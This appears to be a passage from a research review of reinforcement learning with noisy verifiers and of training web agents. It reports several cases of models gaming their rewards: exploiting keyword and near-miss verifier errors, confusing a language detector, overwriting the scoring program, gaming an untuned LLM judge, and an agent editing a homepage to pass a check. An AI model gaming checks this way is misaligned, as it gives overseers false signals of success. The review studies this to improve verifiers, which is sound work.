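Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and the reward is all-or-nothing. The correct advantages are +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If the verifier reverses every reward in the group, the six failures get 1 and the two successes get 0. The advantages become −1.73 for each success and +0.58 for each failure, so the update has the same size but points in the opposite direction.

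If this happens to a share p of groups, the average update is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

where A is the correct advantage. At p = 20%, the model gets 60% of the correct update on average. Groups in which every attempt fails stay harmless, because their rewards are still equal after the reversal.

Errors on individual attempts don't have this property. If all eight attempts fail and the verifier has a 10% chance of reversing each verdict, there is a 57% chance that at least one failure gets the reward. If exactly one does, its advantage is +2.65. Over many groups these mistakes favour no particular behaviour, but they add a lot of random movement that the whole-group version avoids.

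Plesner and colleagues compared the two at 10% noise. The scores below are the best ones reached during training:

| What the verifier reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's result for a whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one attempt | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results for single attempts | 0.854 | 0.875 |

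Errors on individual attempts lowered performance by 3 to 5 points, while errors shared by a group lowered it by about 1 point or less. The exact sizes are uncertain because most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, but individual errors had the larger effect in both models.

The milder result doesn't fit a web agent, because WebArena's checker can err on individual attempts, rejecting one for its wording and accepting another. Web training also produces many groups in which every attempt fails, and wrongly accepting an attempt matters most in those groups.

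### False positives cost more than false negatives

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with different amounts of random error in the reward. Accuracy rose when J was above 0 and fell when J was below 0, as their theory predicts. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model reached 20.8% with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances.

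The theory predicts this order for a model that usually fails. The 1.4-point difference is small, though, and both noisy runs ended well below the clean one.

Random reward errors can lower scores much more in other training set-ups. Across the models that El Mansouri and colleagues trained, the drop ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points. They used a fixed number of passes over the data, penalized drift from the starting model, and left out clipping, which usually limits how far one update can move the model. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points, so the set-up explains part of the loss.

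Reward noise can also lower a model's performance outside the task it was trained on, which an evaluation limited to the training domain would not detect. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% under uncorrected noise.

Llama models perform poorly in several of these experiments, but the noise may not be the whole reason. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on MBPP with clean rewards, it peaked at 0.658 and ended at 0.505. With 10% whole-group noise, it peaked at 0.651 and ended at 0.542. Because the model deteriorated even with clean rewards, it is poorly suited to measuring the effect of incorrect ones.

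### The dispute over wrong answer keys

Random reversals are a convenient model of error, but a wrong answer in a real answer key stays wrong. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys that were supposedly all incorrect, and its MATH-500 score came within 5% of the score from clean training. That would count against the view that reinforcement learning needs an accurate reward.

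Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked a random sample of 20 answers that had been labelled incorrect and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original reference listed only one. In other cases, the checker failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, compared the "incorrect" keys with those lists, and had a second model judge the cases where the formats differed. After checking the process manually, they removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with keys that were really wrong. The 40% in the small sample was evidently higher than the overall rate by chance.

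Training on the cleaned-up wrong keys led to scores 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct keys, 10.0 lower on AIME, and 8.5 lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. It worked no better than training with a reward for putting the answer in the requested format. Training on random numbers as answer keys was much worse and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting scores.

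The wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes, and the model earned an average reward 149% higher on them than on correct keys. Suppose that in eight attempts, the model gives the right answer three times, one particular wrong answer three times, and other wrong answers twice. If the repeated wrong answer is the key, the verifier rejects every success and accepts three of the five failures. J is −0.6 on that question, and the reward reinforces a mistake the model already tends to make.

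Reversing the verdict on a question also makes J negative there, but it rewards every wrong answer to that question equally, so the model has no particular mistake to converge on. This is probably one reason Lv and colleagues found so little damage. Zhu and Kang object that such random reversals don't resemble the fixed rules that usually set these rewards.

Their title overstates the conflict, however. When only 10% of the keys were wrong, the loss averaged 1.5 points, similar to what Plesner and colleagues found at moderate noise levels. Even with every key wrong, the trained model beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt at a problem. It did worse when each had several, so training had made it more consistent but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

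*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the keys wrong. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse once half of the keys were wrong. Gupta and Joshi attribute the dispute to the type of noise, but in these experiments the same type was tolerable for some combinations of model and task and harmful for others. The standard of comparison also matters, because keeping some gain over the untrained model is easier than matching a model trained on correct keys.

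*Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that a model's tolerance for faulty rewards depends on how well its existing abilities fit the task. Llama-3.1-8B gained little from such rewards in mathematics, and neither Llama nor Qwen gained much from them on hard logic problems.

Qwen models' tolerance of noisy rewards on MATH-500 may reflect memorization of the problems. Gupta and Joshi report that completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. But when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, this model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Other researchers attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping or to the model's strength, and the question is still open.

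Natural errors in a reference can also reduce accuracy. Zhu and Kang took 600 tasks from BIRD, a data set in which a model translates a question into a database query, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original version gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one. These tasks are more like web tasks than arithmetic is, because many of the errors come from ambiguous requests.

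### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

To control every verifier error, Egashira and colleagues used a task whose answers a program can check perfectly. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. The researchers trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, the variant of GRPO that discards groups whose rewards are all equal, and introduced one kind of error at a time.

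The table gives the models' success rates on 500 new problems, in percent, as measured by the perfect checker:

| Verifier error during training | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
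| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a harmless keyword | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a harmful keyword | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Qwen3 scored about 3 points lower when the verifier accepted a random half of all wrong answers. But when the verifier accepted wrong answers only if they contained a certain keyword, Qwen3's score could fall to 0.6%, far below its starting score.

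The near-miss error shows how training stalls. By about step 50, the models had learned to give answers close enough to pass, and the verifier accepted almost everything. Nearly all the attempts in each group then got the same reward, so the rewards gave the models nothing more to learn from. Success stayed well above the starting level because an approximately correct calculation needs little change to become correct.

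The keywords had such different effects because the models adopted the whole way of answering that they associated with each one, rather than just adding a word to their usual response. The harmless keyword went with ordinary, mostly correct working, while the harmful one went with a style of response that ended in a made-up number. Once every response in that style earned the reward, careful calculation had no advantage.

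Egashira and colleagues measure this association by a pattern's "conditional advantage", the average advantage, under the perfect checker, of the responses that contain it. In the group with two successes and six failures, a pattern that appears in one success and one failure has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2 = +0.58. A pattern that appears only in failures has a value of −0.58. A positive value means that rewarding the pattern also tends to reward successful responses.

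They then trained OLMo3 about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any response containing a different three-word phrase. These four runs show the range of outcomes:

| Responses with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The verifier's J was at least about 0.85 at the start of all four runs, including the one that collapsed. The randomly lenient verifier in the earlier table had a J of only 0.5, yet OLMo3 reached 87.4% with it. Anyone who audited both verifiers on the untrained model's responses and chose the more accurate one would therefore have picked the verifier from the collapsed run.

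The correct part of the reward eliminated rare phrases associated with bad work before the model could exploit them. Common phrases associated with bad work led to collapse. Phrases associated with good work spread even if they were rare, and training then levelled off too early.

A verifier with a lower error rate doesn't necessarily train a better model. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses their verifier accepted by allowing them on only one side of the true value. The verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up worse. One-sided errors probably teach the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate, whereas errors on both sides partly cancel.

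Making the exploit unreliable helped. When the verifier accepted responses with the harmful keyword 80% of the time instead of always, training slowed a lot but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the error and learned almost normally. Using a perfect checker on one step in ten repaired most of the damage in the runs that levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two.

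False negatives did much less harm, even in an extreme case. One verifier rejected every answer in the language the models normally used, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen3 learned to answer in another language, and OLMo3 learned to confuse the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every correct answer to a certain type of task, a model has no such workaround and will learn nothing from those tasks.

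The main results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but they depended on what the model tended to write. A smaller instruction-tuned model never produced the harmful keyword, so that error had no effect on it. But accepting near misses, which had only stalled the other models, made this one collapse at most of the tolerances tested. The researchers chose these errors deliberately, so the results show that such errors can cause collapse, but not how often real verifiers do.

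### Replacing one real verifier with another

In a more realistic experiment, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that read the program and predicted whether it would pass each test. Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The untrained model scored 0.487, so the weaker judge cut the gain from training roughly in half.

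This result is some of the best evidence that uplift depends on the verifier, because the model and tasks stayed the same. However, it comes from one run per judge, and the two judges differ in their patterns of error as well as their accuracy.

The other verifier swaps that Gupta and Joshi review suggest that better checking has uneven benefits:

- Repairing a mathematical checker's wrong rejections raised the trained model's score from 51.82 to 54.46.
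- Replacing a common mathematical checker with a far more accurate one added only 0.8 points.
- In one study, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse than it had been before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it.
- With one LLM judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed after the model discovered a kind of response that the judge wrongly accepted.

So correcting the cases a strict rule wrongly rejects tends to add a few points, whereas moving to a lenient judge risks losing the whole gain. In the last example, half of the runs with the same judge were fine, and whether the model found the exploit depended on the seed, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

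### Training on tests with natural flaws

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tests whether the natural errors of a widely used test suite cause harm. The author registered the main comparisons before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks. One set of runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per task. The other rewarded programs that passed an extended suite of about 105 tests per task. Both sets used the same tasks, settings and 5 seeds, and each run lasted 400 steps. Models from both sets were scored on held-out tasks with the extended suite.

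The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On the held-out tasks, the model trained on the extended tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained on the original tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The margin for a negligible difference had been set at 1.5 points, and the one-sided 95% upper bound was 0.75. The bound was also within the margin for two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families.

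The extended suite is an imperfect verifier. It replaced the original tests instead of adding to them, and for 313 of 378 tasks the two suites had no test in common. An audit of all 2,821 programs that the original tests rewarded and the extended tests rejected found that 47.57% were wrong. The shares for the other two models were 45.37% and 62.78%. The experiment therefore compares a lenient reward with a stricter but also flawed one, and the difference in true accuracy was smaller than the reported 8.37 points.

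Even so, about half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs, and the same buggy programs received it every time they appeared. Unlike random reversals, these errors don't average out over repeated attempts, so they should have been more harmful. Yet the rate of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, even when the run was twice as long, at 800 steps.

This is probably because the bugs had little in common. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different. The models already produced the same wrong outputs before training, and the study found no sign that training had taught them to look for gaps in the tests. A wrong program that passes three weak tests on one task doesn't help with the next task, unlike a keyword that works on every task.

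A quick check before training could predict which tasks would produce these errors. The study sampled 16 programs per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. The resulting score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of undeserved reward each task later gave out. The score identifies tasks with weak tests, but it doesn't predict damage to the model, because the errors caused hardly any.

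The result applies to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short programs, and at most 800 steps. A stronger model might find a general weakness that these models couldn't. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which the model could overwrite the program that scored it. In one, Phi-4-mini ended up cheating on 99.9% of attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems. In another, only two of eight models learned to cheat without first seeing examples.

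### Could reward errors explain the web results?

By the expert labels, WebArena's rules have a J of about 0.45. If their errors behave like random ones, experiments at a similar or lower J indicate how much uplift they might cost. These uplifts are in percentage points:

| Experiment | J | Clean uplift | Noisy uplift | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, 40% reversed | 0.2 | 71.0 | 67.2 | 95% |
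| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, 30% reversed | 0.4 | 40.3 | 38.3 | 95% |
| Egashira and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B, half of wrong answers accepted | 0.5 | 65.0 | 61.6 | 95% |
| Egashira and colleagues, OLMo3 7B, half of correct answers rejected | 0.5 | 77.3 | 63.8 | 83% |

The 7B model that Xi and colleagues trained gained 12.2 points on WebArena and 47 on TextCraft. If random errors had removed 17% of the WebArena gain, the largest loss in the table, clean rewards would have given about 15 points. The errors would have had to remove about three quarters of the WebArena gain to explain the whole gap between the two tasks.

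Losses that large occur, as with Llama-3.1-8B, so these figures can't rule out the explanation. They probably also make the noisy rewards look better than they are. The models in the table were working in domains that suited them, and some of their gains were easy to get. Egashira and colleagues raised the untrained Qwen3 model's score from 20.6% to 53.3% just by making its word choice less random. An agent that rarely succeeds on the web has less ability to bring out this way. It also trained for only 300 steps.

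Learnable false positives could do enough damage, but they should show up in the training reward. In the arithmetic experiments, the training reward rose quickly towards its maximum while true success stalled or fell. On WebArena, the training reward rose only from about 0.1 to 0.3, so the agent can't have found a trick that the checker accepted on most tasks, though it might have found one that worked on a few.

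Direct evidence from agents that take many steps is scarce. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, write that training studies of agentic verification don't yet exist. The closest is the comparison of judges in *OpenWebRL*, where training with the untuned judge led to higher reward but lower test success. That matches the pattern of a learnable false positive, so verifier quality can limit gains on web tasks when an LLM judge sets the reward. This doesn't show that the mostly rule-based checks on WebArena had the same effect.

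These experiments support a narrower claim than the one about verifiability. Training can produce most of the uplift even when the reward is wrong quite often, as long as the errors don't favour a behaviour the model can repeat from task to task. If they do, training can ruin the model even when the reward is nearly always right. A checker's accuracy on a fixed sample is therefore a poor predictor of how much training will help, and random mistakes in WebArena's checks are probably not the main reason for its smaller gains.

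## How much can reinforcement learning gain on web tasks?

Reinforcement learning has raised scores on WebArena-Lite by as much as 24 percentage points, about twice the gain that Xi and colleagues measured on WebArena. Both gains came from rule-based checks, so such checks don't limit the gain to 12 points. In other web experiments that kept the verifier the same, the gain varied widely with the model's starting skills, its memory of earlier steps and the choice of training tasks. But a weak LLM judge can still ruin a training run.

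### Twice the gain with the same kind of check

In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a multi-turn version of GRPO to train two open models on 647 WebArena tasks, then tested them on the other 165, which make up WebArena-Lite. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained both models on 9,460 demonstrations. The agent read each page as HTML text and received a reward of 1 if it passed WebArena's own checks and 0 if it failed.

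These are the success rates in percent, with the gain from each stage in percentage points:

| Model | Untrained | After warm start | After reinforcement learning | Gain from warm start | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.1 | 20.0 | 33.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 12.1 | 24.2 |

Imitation therefore produced half of the 3B model's total gain and a third of the 8B model's. Reinforcement learning added 23 solved tasks for the 3B model and 40 for the 8B model. The 95% intervals for these gains are about 4 to 23 percentage points for the 3B model and about 14 to 34 for the 8B model, if the tests before and after training are treated as independent samples.

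The 8B model's warm-start score of 20.6% may be slightly too high, because Wei and colleagues report the higher of their own result and the published one for each baseline. If their own warm-started model scored lower, reinforcement learning added more than 24.2 points.

Training may also transfer to the test tasks more easily than it seems. WebArena's tasks come from only 241 templates, so many test tasks probably differ from a training task only in a name or a date. The same is probably true of the 50 test tasks that Xi and colleagues used, so this similarity doesn't obviously explain the difference between the two results.

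The gains varied widely between sites. The 8B model rose from 6.7% to 56.7% on the code-hosting site. The 3B model stayed at 26.9% on the map site and fell from 42.1% to 26.3% on the forum, a loss of about three tasks.

An earlier system, WebRL (2024), reached 42.4% on WebArena-Lite with Llama-3.1-8B, 21.8 points above the same warm-start score. WebRL's curriculum keeps adding new training tasks as the agent improves. GPT-4 writes these tasks, so they have no WebArena check, and a separately trained reward model labels each attempt a success or failure. WebRL also reuses older attempts, whereas WebAgent-R1 learns only from fresh ones.

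The two systems' scores correspond to 70 and 74 solved tasks out of 165, a difference that chance could easily explain. A learned verifier and WebArena's rules thus led to about the same result. The systems differ in too many other ways for this to be a fair test of the verifiers, but the scores don't suggest that either kind of reward limited performance more than the other.

Even these gains are only about half of the 47 points gained on TextCraft and the 49 on SciWorld. But they are close to the 25.6 points on BabyAI, so WebArena's last place in the comparison by Xi and colleagues depends partly on how they trained their models.

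### The same reward from a different starting point

Wei and colleagues also trained the 3B model without a warm start. With the same reward and training tasks, it ended slightly below its original 6.1%. They suspect it rarely earned a reward because it kept producing incomplete or badly formed actions, such as commands missing a required part.

Rare success may be only part of the reason. If all tasks were equally hard and the model attempted each one eight times, a 6.1% success rate would produce both successes and failures on 40% of tasks, compared with 83% at a 20% success rate. Forty percent should be enough to learn something from, though the true share was probably lower because tasks differ in difficulty. Xi and colleagues also trained a 3B model without a warm start, which improved from 10% to 18% on WebArena, so a warm start is not always necessary.

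A better warm start doesn't guarantee a larger uplift either. Wei and colleagues trained another copy of the 3B model on demonstrations with long reasoning written by a stronger model. This copy scored 24.5% before reinforcement learning, 4.5 points above the ordinary warm start, but only 30.3% afterward. With the same verifier, its uplift was 5.8 points, compared with 13.9 from the ordinary warm start. They suggest that it had learned fixed patterns of reasoning and explored less.

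Prompting alone can also change a score by as much as training does. Prompting OpenAI's o4-mini to think before each action raised its success rate from 15.9% to 36.9% and its average number of actions per task from 5 to 10. A poor prompt for the untrained model can therefore make the gain from training look larger than it is.

### Four training projects from 2026

Researchers have since trained web agents in more varied ways, mostly with a model rather than a rule as the verifier.

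In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) used simulated web pages instead of real websites for reinforcement learning. They trained a language model to predict how a page changes after an action, and the agent practised on the predicted pages for up to five steps at a time. A model then gave a reward of 1 if it judged the task complete and 0 otherwise. The agent began as an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from web demonstrations. Its score rose from 15.8% to 31.0% on WebArena and from 28.9% to 38.7% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites.

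Ding and colleagues replaced half of the simulated attempts with expert demonstrations, so these gains can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Agents that trained only on simulated attempts tended to score below the starting model.

In *OpAgent*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model that works from screenshots. A judge model scored each attempt for completing the task, clicking the right elements and avoiding unnecessary steps. A few rules also added a tiny penalty for actions that failed or had no useful effect. Training discarded attempts that ended at a login wall or failed because of the network. On WebArena, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in five attempts rose by 10.7 points, from 27.4% to 38.1%. With one attempt per task, the gain was 8.1 points.

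Guo and colleagues trained on the same WebArena tasks they tested on, so this gain does not measure improvement on held-out tasks. They did not use the reference answers in training. Much of the gain was on the map site, where the score rose from 8.2% to 42.3%. The other four sites gained between 3.5 and 9.3 points.

A larger model's average score on 87 live websites that it had not seen in training rose from 2.01 to 3.56 out of 5. The same judge had supplied the training reward and scored this test, so if the model had learned to raise the judge's scores without getting better at the tasks, its test score would have risen too.

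*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter split, with about 292,000 training tasks and 1,167 test tasks, each on a different website that never appeared in training. Its 8-billion-parameter model improved from 26.2% to 42.9% without a warm start. With so many test tasks, the 95% interval for the gain is only about 13 to 21 points. These are peak scores on the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it would with a checkpoint chosen in advance.

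In WebGym, GPT-4o set the reward by checking each attempt against a list of criteria for the task. It selected the informative screenshots and accepted the attempt only if every criterion was met. If the original task came with a reference answer, that answer took precedence over GPT-4o's judgment. On 80 attempts that people had labelled, using the criteria raised GPT-4o's precision but made it reject more real successes.

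That trade-off suits Bai and colleagues' training method, which makes the actions in accepted attempts more likely and ignores rejected attempts. Wrongly rejecting a success only loses an example, which does less harm than training the model to imitate a wrongly accepted failure.

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang and colleagues trained models on live websites with an LLM judge, using reinforcement learning after a short warm start. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 39.3% across three live-web benchmarks before training, 52.0% after the warm start, and 68.4% after reinforcement learning. Its warm start used only 412 demonstrations from a much larger open model. An 8-billion-parameter version averaged 48.0%, 56.7%, and 68.7% at the same stages.

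The reward uses rules to catch obvious failures and GPT-4.1 to judge the remaining attempts. Training drops any group in which all attempts received the same reward. This prevents a website that blocks every attempt from harming training, but one that blocks only some attempts can still discourage good behaviour.

The table compares the scores just before and after reinforcement learning, in percent:

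| Project | Model size | Test | Training reward | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 8B | WebArena | Verdict of a model | 15.8 | 31.0 | 15.2 |
| Ding and colleagues | 8B | WebVoyager | Verdict of a model | 28.9 | 38.7 | 9.8 |
| Guo and colleagues | 32B | WebArena, best of five attempts | LLM judge and step penalties | 27.4 | 38.1 | 10.7 |
| Bai and colleagues | 8B | 1,167 unseen live websites | GPT-4o with criteria | 26.2 | 42.9 | 16.7 |
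| Yang and colleagues | 4B | Three live-web benchmarks | Rules, then GPT-4.1 | 52.0 | 68.4 | 16.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | 8B | Three live-web benchmarks | Rules, then GPT-4.1 | 56.7 | 68.7 | 12.0 |

These gains all fall between about 10 and 17 points, so the 12.2 points that Xi and colleagues found on WebArena look fairly ordinary. The rows don't form a ranking, though, because a change of test set and set-up can shift a score by as much as training does. Ding and colleagues report that a Llama-3.1-8B agent trained with WebRL scores 26.7% on WebArena, far below its 42.4% on WebArena-Lite.

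### Larger gains without a better verifier

Bai and colleagues more than tripled their uplift without changing the judge. They began with half of the subject areas missing from the training tasks and a mix that favoured harder tasks. In that run, the model peaked at 31.0%, a gain of 4.8 points. The later runs changed the tasks and then the limit on the number of steps:

| Training set-up | Peak success | Gain over the untrained model |
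|---|---|---|
| Half of the subject areas removed | 31.0% | 4.8 |
| All subject areas, mostly medium and hard tasks | 34.5% | 8.3 |
| Easy tasks only | 36.9% | 10.7 |
| Tasks sampled evenly from the whole set | 38.2% | 12.0 |
| The same tasks with a shorter step limit | 42.9% | 16.7 |

Easy tasks helped because there were many of them, spread across many websites. The hard tasks came from a smaller set, and the model started to overfit when it saw them repeatedly. The shorter step limit cut off attempts that would have succeeded only after many unnecessary steps, which pushed training toward direct solutions.

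The agent also needed to remember earlier pages, for example to compare two products, so Bai and colleagues had the model write an updated memory at every step. Before training, the model scored slightly worse with this memory prompt than with the standard one, 26.2% against 27.4%. During training, it improved much more with the memory than without it.

Memory had a similar effect in *OpenWebRL*. When Yang and colleagues removed the agent's earlier reasoning from its input, the score after training fell by 14.6 points on WebVoyager, 23.7 on Online-Mind2Web (300 long tasks on live websites) and 8.6 on DeepShop (shopping tasks with several requirements). In a separate run, removing the short messages that tell the agent whether its last action worked lowered the score by 5 to 8 points.

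Neither change altered the reward. An agent that can't detect whether a click worked may repeat it until it runs out of steps, and the verifier will correctly give it a reward of 0.

The warm start mattered most on difficult tasks. On the hard part of Online-Mind2Web, reinforcement learning added 22.3 points after a warm start but only 2.3 points without one. The two runs reached similar training rewards, so the reward curves alone would not have shown the difference.

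More demonstrations were not always better. Yang and colleagues warm-started a model on about 1,900 demonstrations from a broader, less carefully selected set. It started out strong, but reinforcement learning soon stopped helping, and the model finished below the one that had seen about 400. *WebAgent-R1* reports the same pattern with the long written reasoning, so a small gain from reinforcement learning can mean that the warm start left the model less able to learn.

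### When only the judge changes

*OpenWebRL* also provides the most direct test of the reward on live websites, because Yang and colleagues repeated the training with different judges. The 4B model averaged 68.4% with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 68.3% with an 8B judge they had trained to imitate GPT-4.1. Test scores were much lower with the untuned 8B judge, which the agent learned to game.

Both judges have about 8 billion parameters, so the failure must come from the kind of verdicts the untuned judge gave. The tuned judge had learned from 12,500 attempts, taken from various runs and labelled by GPT-4.1. It disagreed with GPT-4.1 on about one in ten held-out attempts, but this made no difference to the average result. That fits the controlled experiments in mathematics and code, where moderate errors did little harm unless the model could learn to trigger them.

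The averages are nearly equal, but the results differ by benchmark. With the imitation judge, the agent scored 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager and 4.7 points higher on DeepShop. The DeepShop difference is only seven tasks out of 150, and live websites change between tests.

This experiment only partly supports the claim that cleaner rewards lead to larger gains. It shows that a worse judge than GPT-4.1 can ruin training, but not that a better one would add anything. The imitation judge learned from GPT-4.1's verdicts and probably shares many of its mistakes. Testing whether a better judge helps would require training the same agent with one that agrees with people more often than GPT-4.1 does.

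The remaining failures suggest that such a judge would add little to the measured score. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by the trained 4B model and sorted them by cause:

- 51 involved access to the website or other faults in the environment.
- 27 involved poor reasoning or losing track of a requirement.
- 13 involved misreading the page or acting on the wrong element.
- 9 involved an unclear task or a problem with the judge.

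Even if every case in the last group were the judge's fault, 91 of the 100 failures would remain. The review covered only failures, so it couldn't find attempts that the judge had wrongly accepted. Still, environment noise caused over five times as many of these failures as the tasks and the judge combined. If the sample is typical, about 16% of all the agent's attempts fail because of blocked pages and similar faults.

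Unreliable simulated pages also reduced the gain in *DynaWeb*. When Ding and colleagues replaced their trained page predictor with the same model before training, the agent's WebArena score fell from 31.0% to 20.9%, and its gain fell from 15.2 points to 5.1. Environment noise probably caused the drop, but they also describe the page predictor as a source of feedback on the task, so the swap may have changed the reward too.

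The trained predictor also made mistakes. About 36% of actions led to a different page, and in 12% of those cases the prediction was completely wrong. If these errors are independent, about one in five five-step simulated attempts contains at least one completely wrong page. The agent still improved, with the help of the real demonstrations.

### Clean checks on easy and hard web tasks

WorkArena checks tasks by reading the records in ServiceNow's business software, and Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts in their sample. If accurate checking were enough for large gains, training on WorkArena should work well.

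In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) compared WorkArena with MiniWoB++, a set of small practice web pages that is also scored by a program. Tasks typically take 2 to 5 steps in MiniWoB++ and 3 to 10 in WorkArena. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, either directly or after a warm start on successful attempts by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

They tested each agent on new versions of the training tasks and on entirely new tasks. The table gives success rates in percent:

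| Training | MiniWoB++, new versions | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new versions | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5 | 43.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| Warm start only | 55.2 | 56.7 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| Warm start, then reinforcement learning | 67.2 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 28.8 |

On new versions of the training tasks, reinforcement learning without a warm start added 14 points on MiniWoB++ and nothing on WorkArena. After a warm start, it added 12 points on MiniWoB++ and 7 on WorkArena. The 2.4-point gain on entirely new WorkArena tasks is smaller than its margin of error.

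Qwen2.5-7B's results were similar, although Vattikonda and colleagues trained it to imitate its own successful attempts instead of using GRPO. Without a warm start, it gained 19.7 points on new versions of the MiniWoB++ tasks and lost 0.7 on WorkArena.

Task difficulty explains this better than the verifier does. On 14 of WorkArena's 33 tasks, neither imitation nor reinforcement learning produced a success. Many of these tasks involved sorting and filtering, which are hard even for much stronger models. The teacher had few successes to demonstrate, and the agent found none by exploring, so there were no successes to reward, even with a perfect check.

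WorkArena's checks could also be tricked. In long training runs, Vattikonda and colleagues saw an agent edit its homepage to add a direct link to a hardware order form, when it was supposed to order through a catalogue. The check accepted the order, though whether it should have is debatable. The link also stayed in place for other agents, adding noise to their environment, and some of them failed because the page had changed.

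Results for Llama-3.1-8B allow a rough comparison across three web benchmarks. After a warm start, reinforcement learning added 12.0 points on MiniWoB++, 7.0 on WorkArena and 24.2 on WebArena-Lite. The gain was largest on WebArena-Lite, which has the most documented checking errors. The training methods and starting scores differed, so this doesn't show that errors are harmless, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that checking accuracy is the main limit on the gain.

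### WebShop against ALFWorld

A fairer comparison between web tasks and a rule-based world would keep the model, the algorithm and the type of reward the same. The *VH-GPO* experiments come close. They used ordinary GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop and on ALFWorld, the household text game. A program gave an all-or-nothing reward in both.

After training, the model made a perfect purchase on 71.6% of the web tasks in WebShop and completed 59.4% of the ALFWorld tasks. These final scores don't show how much the model improved, but ALFWorld could have had the larger gain only if the untrained model had scored more than 12 points higher on WebShop than on ALFWorld.

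WebShop is much simpler than the real web. It has one shop, a handful of page types and no pop-ups or login walls, and its scoring program has direct access to the record of the purchased product. In this setting, an agent can learn to search, click through pages and choose among options about as well as it learns to handle objects in a simulated kitchen. So web navigation itself doesn't explain a small gain on WebArena. The cause must be something that WebArena has and WebShop lacks, such as larger and more varied sites, longer tasks or less reliable checks.

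### Trained and prompted agents in 2026

The highest WebArena scores mostly come from systems built around large proprietary models, with little or no reinforcement learning by the systems' developers. In January 2026, Guo and colleagues ranked their own system first, at 71.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro planned the work, checked each step and wrote the final answer, while a Qwen model with only supervised training located the elements to click. The system also used tips that people had written for each website. It did not include the developers' reinforcement-trained model, which solved 38.1% of the tasks in five attempts.

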